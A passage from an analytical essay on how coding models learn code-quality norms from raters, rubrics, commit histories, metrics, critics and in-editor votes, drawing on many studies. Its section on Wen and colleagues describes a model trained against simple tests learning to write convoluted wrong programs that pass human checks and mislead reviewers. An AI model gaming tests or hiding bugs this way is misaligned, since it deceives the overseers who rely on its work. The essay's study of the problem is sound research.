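The programming language a rater works in could also matter. Wang and colleagues report the programming languages of the tasks but not which ones the raters work in. Go functions usually return errors as ordinary values, which the calling code checks immediately. A Go programmer rating Python might therefore want more explicit checks than a Python programmer would. A company could test this by having Go and Python programmers rate the same pairs of Python responses.

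Employers probably influence raters too, as Mokhova and colleagues' survey suggests. A company with thousands of engineers may want a docstring on every function because strangers will read it, while a start-up may expect to throw the code away in a month. Some raters may work for such an employer while also rating code. Efrati's *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic’s Coding Race* describes a company that sells access to part-time software engineers. Other raters may be freelancers who rarely see their code again after handing it over, and so have less reason to care about maintenance.

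Marlin pays a fixed fee of $280 per task, so a contractor who finishes in one hour earns $280 an hour, and one who spends three hours tracing every error path earns about $93 an hour. For comparison, Business Insider reports that Scale AI and Mercor, another supplier, offered software engineers up to $110 an hour. A fixed fee rewards quick judgements, which should favour code that looks good at first sight. Snorkel's reviewers could counteract this by sending back careless work, but contractors might then learn to choose whatever the reviewers like. Business Insider gives no evidence of how the fee affects contractors' choices.

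Some evidence suggests that the supplier affects how raters judge answers. Scale AI's raters mostly expressed clear preferences, while those from Translated, which handled NVIDIA's multilingual questions, more often said that one answer was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also point out that the multilingual questions may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers. Lambert's description of a typical contract suggests that buyers may influence raters' judgements too. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer may throw out much of the early data, so raters who stay would have time to learn what the buyer accepts.

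Outsiders have learned about some of these projects only by accident. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept clients' project files in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 of them, including at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's Bard chatbot. The contents TechRepublic describes cover topics such as complex questions and expressive speech, so outsiders learn little from even this leak about how raters are told to judge code.

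An AI company can also pick up employers' coding norms without asking anyone to compare two programs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data supplier, asked contractors for real files from their work, including code repositories, along with the original request for each. OpenAI told them to remove or anonymise personal and proprietary material. Even then, a repository written at a bank would probably follow the bank's rules on comments and error handling, whether or not the contractor who uploaded it agreed with them.

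## Norms written into rubrics, commits and code metrics

A company can train a model on preferences without paying anyone to choose between two programs. It can write its criteria as a rubric, treat programmers' edits to their own code as choices, use another model's critiques, or measure the code with a tool. Someone still has to decide what to reward, and that person often never sees the code.

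### The same criteria with different weights

In a rubric for code, each criterion is usually a short statement that is true or false of a program. During training, the coding model makes several attempts at a request, and an AI judge marks which statements each attempt satisfies. The reward is the weighted share:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the program satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't.

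Suppose two engineers agree on five criteria for the port function and on which version meets each one. They disagree only about the weights, from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential), because one is thinking of a desktop program and the other of a server.

| Criterion | Satisfied by | Desktop weight | Server weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the configured port when the entry is valid | A and B | 3 | 3 |
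| Keeps the program running when the entry is missing | B | 3 | 1 |
| Documents what the function does | B | 2 | 1 |
| Reports a missing entry | A | 1 | 3 |
| Contains no needless code | A | 1 | 2 |
| Score of version A | | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score of version B | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The weights alone reverse the ranking. The first criterion has the highest weight in both rubrics but doesn't affect the order, because both versions satisfy it.

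A third program could earn full marks from both engineers by documenting the fallback, logging a warning and returning 8080. It would still be wrong on a server where every installation must set a port. Neither engineer wrote the criterion "never listens on a port that nobody configured", and changing the weights of the criteria they did write can't make up for the omission.

When a model writes the criteria, the person who wrote its prompt has already decided part of what counts as good code. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and puts style and conciseness under Optional. A company that reused it for code would be deciding, before a model was given any program, that comments matter less than missing entries. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes the aims of software as competing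 criteria that are hard to reduce to one number.

### Rubrics written from the repository

A rubric based only on the request can't reflect a project's own conventions, so Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a coding agent explore the project before writing the rubric (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026). The agent wrote four to eight criteria about keeping the change small and local, and three to six on each of three other topics: meeting the request, leaving tests and unrelated code alone, and behaving correctly when run. If all the criteria had equal weight, the ones about size and location could make up 18% to 47% of the score.

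They tested the rubrics on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests. Two models made 16 attempts at every problem, and GPT-5 graded the attempts against the rubric. The table gives the share of problems on which the selected attempt passed the tests.

| How the attempt was selected | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
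| By a judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics helped find working code. But tests decided which selections were right, so the table can't show whether the rubrics captured what maintainers want. Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores only to select attempts, although they also propose using them for training.

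In the same paper, some attempts passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria they had failed and rated 54% useful, often because the attempt had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It rated the other 46% of little use, for example because they required one particular fix. Fixes written by the projects' own developers averaged more than 0.8 but tended to lose points for the place or size of the change, which means the agent had enforced a rule that those developers hadn't followed.

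In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) told the agent to write only rubric criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. On 400 problems with both passing and failing attempts, a passing attempt outscored a failing one about 83% of the time. Even so, passing attempts that resembled the project's actual fix scored higher than other passing attempts.

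Gerek and colleagues define the ideal weights as those a maintainer familiar with the project would choose, but say that in their study "no person sets them". Their instructions limit criteria about added tests to the lowest weight. Programmers disagree about this, and a team that rejects every fix without a test would want the highest weight. The researchers then refined the instructions with an automated search, using test results as feedback. Names and comments don't affect whether tests pass, so the search was unlikely to favour criteria about them.

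Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain and define what they would accept into each one, according to its *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading combines tests with rubrics that cover style, test quality and keeping to the scope of the task. Of all the rubrics described here, these are arguably the most representative of people who maintain the code. The work took more than 40 hours per task. Cognition uses the result as a benchmark and acknowledges that rubric grading is subjective.

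### Rubrics for how an agent works

ByteDance has used rubrics in training to judge an agent's working habits. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that test results don't show whether an agent worked efficiently, repeated useless commands, or introduced a bug and later removed it. They had a judge model choose among an agent's possible next steps using four equally weighted, human-written criteria: following a set workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. They kept a run for training only if its final code also passed the tests.

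A model trained on 500 of these runs solved more SWE-bench Verified problems than one trained on runs selected by tests alone. The criteria may not explain all of the difference, because the judge could also see the correct fix for each training problem. The prescribed workflow includes running tests and writing a script that reproduces the bug, so the model was learning one team's idea of how to debug.

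In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an agent writes a new rubric for each problem. The rubric can specify which files should be relevant, what kind of edit to make and how many steps are reasonable. Naming the expected files makes grading easier, but it could penalise a sound fix in other files, a fault Gerek and colleagues tried to avoid.

### Preferences mined from GitHub

When a programmer replaces one version of a file with another, the project's history contains something close to a preference pair. For Themis, Paul and colleagues collected about 127,000 of their 354,000 training pairs from such commits, in five steps:

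1. They searched GitHub for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. They used search terms suggested by language models to find examples for each of their five criteria, then trained a classifier on those examples to find more.
3. They kept changes that the project had merged and not reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks), five contributors and ten reported issues.
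4. They asked several language models to rate how much each change improved the code on the chosen criterion, and dropped changes with mixed or unclear aims.
5. They had a model invent a request that either version could answer, and labelled the newer version as preferred.

The remaining pairs came from sources such as programming contests, code search data and programs into which a model had inserted bugs. The benchmark has 8,866 pairs in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

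The largest Themis model scored 88% on readability and maintainability, but its results differed greatly between the two sets of pairs behind that score. It chose the newer version in 90.2% of the 1,371 pairs that Paul and colleagues mined from commits. On 128 pairs from another collection, where the analysis tool CodeQL had confirmed each maintainability fix, it was right 59.4% of the time. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on fixes of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 68%.

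The CodeQL pairs may be harder, since Athene-RM-70B's score also fell, from 77.5% on the mined pairs to 53.9% on the CodeQL pairs. But the mined benchmark pairs, although from different projects, were selected using the same search terms and the same kind of model review as the training pairs. Part of the 90% may therefore reflect agreement with the selection method.

Paul and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the model did not simply learn to recognise newer files. A smaller Themis model trained only on security pairs got 59% of the readability pairs right, and one trained only on correctness pairs got 62%. If newer files shared an obvious feature, both models should have done much better.

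### Is later code better code?

The best argument for learning from commits is that the programmer knew the project and thought the change worth making, and the project accepted it. A rater paid by the task has no such stake in the project. The training commits were also made before March 2019, so they show programmers' habits before coding models were widely used.

But a project that merged the new version had usually accepted the old one too. Suppose a team replaces version A of the port function with B in a commit titled "Handle exception when port is missing". Two years later, after a long search for a misspelt entry, someone restores A with the message "Stop hiding configuration errors". The two commits could produce training pairs with opposite labels.

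Paul and colleagues told the model to write requests that would lead a developer to either version "with equal likelihood", so the reason for each change would probably be lost. This makes the comparison fair, but the model has to leave out details such as the server and its required port, because they would favor version A. The reward model then can't learn that the right choice depends on those details.

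The search terms also reflect norms. The terms for readability and maintainability include "single responsibility", "visitor pattern" and "shotgun surgery", which come from the literature on object-oriented design. They also include "omitted exception" and "omitted else", which would tend to match commits that add handling for more cases. None of these terms refers to comments. The terms for correctness include "handle exception" and "handle null", so the commit that introduced B would match.

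A pair then reaches the training data only if the language models judge the programmer's change to be an improvement. If the models rate comments more highly than programmers do, they could drop commits that delete comments. The instructions for the finished reward model call for comments "where necessary", which is more balanced than NVIDIA's instructions to its raters.

The sample leaves out most of the world's programmers. It contains no private company code and few small personal projects. The search terms are in English, so the method will usually miss projects whose developers describe their changes in another language. Of the mined readability pairs in the benchmark, 365 are in Python and only 13 in C. The limit of one file per commit also excludes many changes that matter most to maintainers, such as splitting an overgrown module into several files. Code that nobody needed to change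 produces no pairs, though some of it may be the best in the project.

### Critiques written by a model

An earlier method used a model's judgments instead of programmers'. For CodeUltraFeedback, published in 2024, Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui collected four answers to each of 10,000 programming requests from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 then scored and critiqued the answers on five qualities: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. They turned the scores into preference pairs for training CodeLlama-7B, a small open model.

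GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the dataset now matters mainly as an early example of a common practice. The researchers chose the five qualities, but GPT-3.5's scores determined what counted as readable in each case. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, so CodeLlama may have indirectly learned some of the preferences of OpenAI's raters. Readers can use the written critiques to check the reasons given for a score, which they couldn't do with a label alone. But programmers may still disagree with a plausible critique, and AI judges make errors.

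### Preferences defined by a metric

The researchers behind *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* used tools to decide which program in a pair was better. They worked with 4,500 programming puzzles, collected solutions from people and models, and built a set of pairs for each of six preferences. For three of them, they consider the best answer objectively verifiable:

- correctness, based on how solutions performed on the puzzle's tests;
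- security, where the worse program contained a vulnerability that the researchers had inserted;
- freedom from "code smells", patterns that suggest a deeper problem, as detected by the tool Pylint.

They consider the other three open-ended, because a better solution might always exist:

- efficiency, measured by the number of processor instructions;
- low complexity, measured by the number of independent paths through the program;
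- conciseness, measured by length in tokens (the small pieces into which software divides text).

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred program, with direct preference optimisation, which only requires the preferred program to become more likely relative to the rejected one. The second method can therefore raise the probability of a third program. In the researchers' example, a model starts with probabilities of 30% for the preferred program, 20% for the rejected one and 50% for a third that nobody compared. Training could end at 20%, 0% and 80%, where the method's loss would be zero even though the preferred program had become less likely.

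That could help if the third program is faster than both and do harm if it fails the tests. The researchers therefore predicted that fine-tuning alone would be enough when the best answer is verifiable, and that adding preference optimisation afterwards would help in the open-ended cases. They trained six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

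| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved within five attempts | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Secure programs | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| No code smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| More efficient than the reference | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Less complex than the reference | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
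| Shorter than the reference | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

Apart from the first two rows, the figures are shares of the programs that passed all their tests. They fit the prediction, but several of the differences are tiny. The test set had 500 puzzles, so the gap between 27.0% and 25.8% is six puzzles. For five of the six models, fine-tuning alone led to more puzzles with a program that was both correct and less complex than the reference. The researchers suggest that preference optimisation made the programs simpler but less often correct.

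The rise from 30.0% to 96.2% is more relevant to whose norms a model learns. About 3,400 examples chosen by a complexity formula were enough to make nearly all of the model's working programs simpler than the reference. A model can evidently learn a norm thoroughly whether or not any programmer holds it.

No programmer compared the programs in these pairs. The researchers state that people prefer concise code and simpler control flow, then use the metrics as a proxy for those preferences. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a rule that always picks the shortest solution can't account for the JetBrains developers' complaint about code that explains too little. The solutions were also written for puzzles, so nobody has to maintain them.

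The port function shows that the metrics don't account for what kind of program the code is for or how clear its names are. Version A is shorter than B and has one path through it instead of three, so it scores better on both measures, whether the program is a desktop application or a server. Version C has uninformative names but scores at least as well as A on both. With its default settings, Pylint warns about A because it has no docstring and about B because it catches every exception. Whether either version counts as free of smells depends on which warnings the researchers chose to include, so this can be verified only after someone has made that choice.

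### The price of a written norm

These methods cost much less than human judgement. A complexity formula costs almost nothing. Gerek and colleagues paid a median of 25 cents to write a rubric and half a cent to score an attempt, so grading 16 attempts at a problem costs about 33 cents, including the rubric. A Marlin contractor earned $280 for one task, which would cover more than 800 such problems.

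A written norm is also easier to challenge. An engineer who sees the desktop rubric can object that a missing entry should stop the program, and the company can change the weight and recalculate every score without collecting new labels.

But people can only challenge criteria they read. Huang and colleagues apply the same four criteria to every problem, and a team could discuss them in an afternoon. Gerek and colleagues set the number of criteria by the size of the project's own fix, using about 12 for a 48-line change. If a company generated rubrics of that length for 1,200 training problems, it would have more than 14,000 criteria, and probably nobody would read most of them. The company could still ask maintainers to set the weights for a random sample of rubrics, then check how often the new weights change which attempt ranks first.

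## Can raters tell correct code from code that looks correct?

Programmers disagree about comments and brevity, but hardly anyone would knowingly choose a wrong program over a right one, so the difficulty is noticing the error. In the port example, the polished code with a bug won most comparisons once raters caught the bug less than 37.5% of the time. Several research teams have measured how often people catch bugs, and the rate varies a lot with the bug and the working conditions.

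### Eighteen developers judge short functions

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built CodeFavor, a method for training a model to pick the better of two programs. To see how well people do this, they gave pairs of Python programs to 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other failed at least one test. In another 352, one program ran faster, and in 207, one contained a security weakness that a scanning tool had detected. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so each pair took more than 23 minutes of developers' time.

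The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores include half a point for every pair on which they reached no decision. Liu and colleagues also published how much those pairs contributed, so it is possible to work out the actual verdicts:

| Criterion | Chose the better program | No decision | Chose the worse program | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
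| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers' security score is only slightly better than guessing because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose one program as more secure, they were right about seven times in eight. Their main error was failing to see that one program was vulnerable. On efficiency they usually chose one program over the other, and in a fifth of the pairs they chose the slower one.

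The developers' confidence ratings did not reflect any of this. They could rate their confidence as low, high or very high, and nobody chose "low" in any category.

Undecided votes do little harm in this study, but NVIDIA's scale had no option for a tie. A rater who saw no difference in security would have had to choose based on something else, such as documentation or length. The developers in the study identified the safer program in only 22.7% of the pairs, so most of the labels could have been based on those other qualities.

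Raters in ordinary projects probably do worse than 84.9% on correctness. The correctness pairs came from collections of small programming exercises, and the developers' notes suggest they could run these functions to check them. Also, a person always wrote the correct program and a model always wrote the wrong one, so differences in style may have revealed some answers.

Liu and colleagues also removed the comments from the programs, because comments "should not affect the outcome". But they had removed comments from part of CodeFavor's training data because comments written by a model may let faulty code "sound right". If so, comments can affect the outcome, and the study left out one of the most likely causes of error. When the researchers put the comments back, two of their own models became about 4 and 6 percentage points less accurate at judging correctness. They didn't report running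 the same test with people.

The developers' mistakes tended to involve details. One task was to count certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case". In another, they couldn't tell apart two programs that behaved differently only when the input was zero. A misspelt entry in a configuration file is the same sort of detail.

The study also compared developers with 2024 models, the best of which chose the correct program in 68.9% of pairs. Newer models have long since replaced those, so the gap doesn't show how current models compare with developers.

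Finally, the developers compared pairs of model-written solutions to 309 tasks and chose the one they would use. Liu and colleagues excluded ties and conflicting choices, which left 145 pairs. Even a careful group with plenty of time produced a usable preference for fewer than half of the tasks.

### Programs that pass a rater's own tests

The wrong programs in those pairs came from models that had not been trained on these developers' judgements. Such training might make the remaining bugs harder to find, because a program gets no reward if the rater notices its bug. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a small coding model and hard programming problems with about 34 tests each.

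They didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they imitated raters instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This was a fair imitation, since people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

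Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs from the model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval rate.

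The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, while the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The student found the fault in the earlier model's program because it was in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program was too convoluted to follow, so the student relied on tests, and the program passed them all.

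Code can therefore look good because of how it behaves as well as how neatly it is presented. Wen and colleagues report that students often began by looking for code that might crash on unusual input, and that the trained model wrote less of it. One rejected program, for a problem about giving change in a ticket queue, read the item two places back in a list, which the researchers say could cause an error at the start of the queue. In Python, reading back past the start usually returns an item from the end of the list without any error, which is worse because the program continues with the wrong value. A rater who looks for crashes would rate version B of the port function highly, since its catch-all clause prevents them.

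Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. That claim is now weaker, because other researchers examined the published code and found that it cut off each programming problem after 384 tokens, which removed the end of about 30% of the descriptions. The model's own programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. A model given only part of a problem is less likely to solve it, and may learn only to pass the easy tests.

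The faults were more serious in the paper's other experiment, on questions about long stories, where the model saw only the beginning of each story and the reward model saw none of it. The critics repeated part of that experiment with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. This time accuracy rose along with the reward instead of falling. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result.

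The original team replied that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater who has no time to read it. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people could disagree about how far this setup counts as unintended. The first point is reasonable for small developers, but it does not make the experiment a good guide to companies that have the computing power to show a model the whole problem.

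The critics did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the human judgements, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. A comparison in the original paper supports their view. Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward for passing all the tests, and correctness improved while false approvals rose much less. If that run had the same 384-token limit, the limit alone can't explain why students approved so many more wrong programs after the model was trained on two tests.

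The experiment supports a narrower finding, that if training selects programs that pass a few simple tests, people who check programs with such tests will approve more wrong ones. The reward came from tests, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs. It also involved only ten students, each deciding whether one program was correct rather than choosing between two.

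### What contractors miss in fifty minutes

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI asked contractors who produced its training data to review short Python answers from ChatGPT. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into the answers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but they still missed many of the bugs. Two AI critics, one of them an ordinary version of ChatGPT, caught substantially more.

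McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why. The main reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

The inserted bugs were harder to spot than the average mistake. Contractors had tested them on an AI critic and tried to choose ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers also used a set of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a rater had already noticed. That set is biased toward easier bugs, because it excludes every bug that the first rater missed. The true rate at which raters overlook natural bugs probably lies somewhere between the rates for the two sets.

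### Help from a critic

The same study tested a remedy in which contractors received comments from CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique faulty code, before writing their own reviews. On the natural bugs, these contractors wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. This suggests that a second human rater finds little of what the first one missed. The two figures don't measure how many flawless ratings were wrong, because the 24% covers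 only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

Automated help can also narrow a reviewer's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. Those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. If raters work in the same way, a critic that comments mostly on style would make their labels depend even more on style.

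Critics have improved since then. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can read the whole project and run its code. Both abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Its designers wanted it to make a comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

$$p \, S - V - (1-p) \, F > 0$$

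Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the effort of checking it, and $F$ is the extra damage done by a false alarm. If a correct comment saves 40 minutes, checking takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 30%. That suits a busy engineer, but the reviewer will leave some real bugs unreported. A rater who takes its silence as proof of correctness will approve code that contains them. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk.

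They also recommend a different, more sensitive checker for training, where false alarms do less harm. They warn that a coding model trained too hard against such a checker may become overly cautious, which could be another reason models write needless defensive checks.

A critic's comments can be more useful than its final verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong fixes. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, 16 of them after naming the defect in its review. A rater who read those 16 reviews could have rejected the fixes instead of approving them on the verdict alone.

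### Vague comments and misplaced confidence

The explanations that models attach to their own code are also a kind of help, and raters see them far more often than a critic's review. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how these explanations affect people's judgement. Each of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw ten short functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code stating something that should be true of every correct result. The programmers could assume that the function was right and had to decide whether the assertion was.

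They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. If half of all assertions were wrong, about 41% of those they accepted would be wrong. They reported about the same confidence, roughly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or not.

The hardest example involved a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion, with shorter names, amounts to this:

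```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion is wrong, although it seems to check everything in the description, including that no value appears twice in the result. If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the right-hand side is `[1, 1]`, so the assertion rejects the correct answer, `[1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised that it was wrong.

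Some of the assertions had a comment explaining them, but even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgement. People who saw comments that left out part of what the assertion required were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who saw no comment, and were more confident. The increase in confidence was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy was significant only when compared with people who saw accurate comments.

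Interviews with ten more programmers suggest how this happens. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the description or comment first and then looked at the code to confirm it. A rater who reads version B of the port function this way will see that its docstring mentions a fallback to 8080 and that the code returns 8080. If the specification requires an error, both are wrong, and the rater can discover this only by going back to the specification.

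These percentages may not carry over to whole programs, because assertions are denser than most code and older OpenAI models wrote the ones in the study. The finding about comments is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether documentation can hide a mistake.

### When errors favour the better-looking program

A shortage of time makes such errors more likely. Kaufman and colleagues found that people who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123. Readers can accept quickly because nothing prompts them to continue, but to reject an assertion they usually have to find an example that fails. Marlin's fixed fee per task is worrying for this reason. But extra time helps only if raters spend it looking for a failure, and OpenAI's contractors had plenty of time. Knowing that a model wrote the code may not change how people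 look for faults either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, people spent longer on code labelled as model-written but scrutinised it in the same way.

The length of the code probably matters too, although almost all the evidence comes from short programs. McAleese and colleagues point out that their test answers were short and that real bugs can be spread over many lines. Marlin's contractors judge changes to entire projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines. This could mean that the code got better or that reviewers were reading less of it. Someone who skims a long change will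 still see its docstrings, tidy names and number of tests.

Running the code helps when the rater chooses an input that exposes the bug. OpenAI also gave contractors pairs of solutions to competition problems, one correct and one not, with 20 minutes to decide and no way to run them. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run programs, but the model had learned to write wrong programs that passed the simple tests they used. The same limit applies when people run code before voting on it.

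Running the port functions could even make the label worse. If the rater tries an empty file, A stops with an error message and B returns 8080. A rater who hasn't checked the specification may conclude that A is broken and choose B, the wrong program.

Expertise helps most when it concerns the particular fault. In one of Liu and colleagues' security pairs, two programs looked up a running process by its number. One passed the request through the system's command shell, which would also execute any command an attacker had hidden in that input. The other called the lookup program directly, so the hidden command would have been harmless text. All three developers preferred the dangerous version. General experience may not prevent such mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted who judged correctly. A company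 that wants reliable security labels should therefore choose raters for their knowledge of security rather than their seniority.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a plain correct program and a polished wrong one, which is the comparison that matters most for training. Researchers could write four versions of each function, correct and wrong, each with and without documentation, and have raters compare them under different time limits. If documentation sways only raters who miss the bug, they should catch it equally often in both wrong versions. If documentation also reassures raters, as the vague comments seem to have done, they should catch fewer bugs in the documented version. Asking raters to ignore style would then not be enough, because the comments would already have affected what they noticed.

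## What developers choose while they work

Developers who accept a code suggestion at work usually know what the program is for and have to work with the code, at least briefly, while paid raters never use the code they judge. Developers' choices could therefore be better evidence about good code than paid comparisons, and companies now record enormous numbers of these choices.

### Two suggestions in one editor

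Copilot Arena is a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. When a developer pauses, the extension shows proposed continuations from two models, one above the other. Tab accepts the upper one, Shift+Tab accepts the lower one, and a developer who wants neither keeps typing. The extension puts the proposals in random order and waits until both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted each acceptance as a vote and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people in three months.

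People took a median of 7 seconds to choose, and 86% of the time they chose the upper proposal. The random order stops this position bias from favouring any one model, but many votes still carry little information about the code. The 86% would result if 72% of votes went to the upper proposal whatever it contained and the other 28% depended on the code. If four-fifths of that 28% went to version B of the port function over version A, B would win 58% of all votes. Training can still turn a majority that small into a nearly fixed habit, as in the example of the generalists and maintainers.

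The bias toward the upper proposal doesn't seem to be a reflex, because people who chose it took a median of 6 seconds, enough to read a few lines. People who chose the lower one took a median of 9 seconds, and took longer when the two proposals were similar, which suggests that they were comparing them. Those who chose the upper one took no longer when the proposals were similar, so many of them probably read it, found it good enough and carried on working.

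An early post by Arena, which hosts the project's leaderboard, fits this explanation. When their proposals were in the upper position, developers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87% of the time and Gemini Flash 85%. In the lower position, the rates were 23% and 13%. The models differed mainly when a developer had a reason to look past the first proposal.

Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by these votes and compared the ranking with those from other evaluations. The rank correlation with three benchmarks that use fixed problems was between −0.15 and 0.10, so the orders were practically unrelated. It was 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chat answers. Each comparison covered at most ten models, so these figures would change considerably if one or two models changed places. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the kind of work. Only 18%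 of their data involved algorithm design, which many benchmarks focus on, and models' win rates varied far more by type of task than by programming language. The low correlations therefore don't show that developers were choosing incorrect code.

AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025) reports that the extension had recorded more than 25,000 comparisons by April 2025, and that companies had used these votes to evaluate new completion models from Mistral AI and Inception AI before their release.

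### Edits that developers ask for

Copilot Arena also lets developers highlight some code, type an instruction and choose between two edited versions. In over 3,000 of these votes on six models, Arena found that people tended to prefer models with shorter responses. NVIDIA's code raters, by contrast, preferred answers that were 19% longer on average. Arena acknowledges that the models with shorter responses may simply have been better. An edit to a file also needs less explanation than a chat reply. Still, the difference suggests that paid raters' preference for length may not carry over to people in the middle of their work.

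The instructions are short, with a median length of 34 characters. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from some of them. One developer wrote "do not use R style, use python style", and others pasted in an error message or just asked the model to fix the highlighted code. The model has to infer the rest of the request from the file, the highlighted lines and the cursor position.

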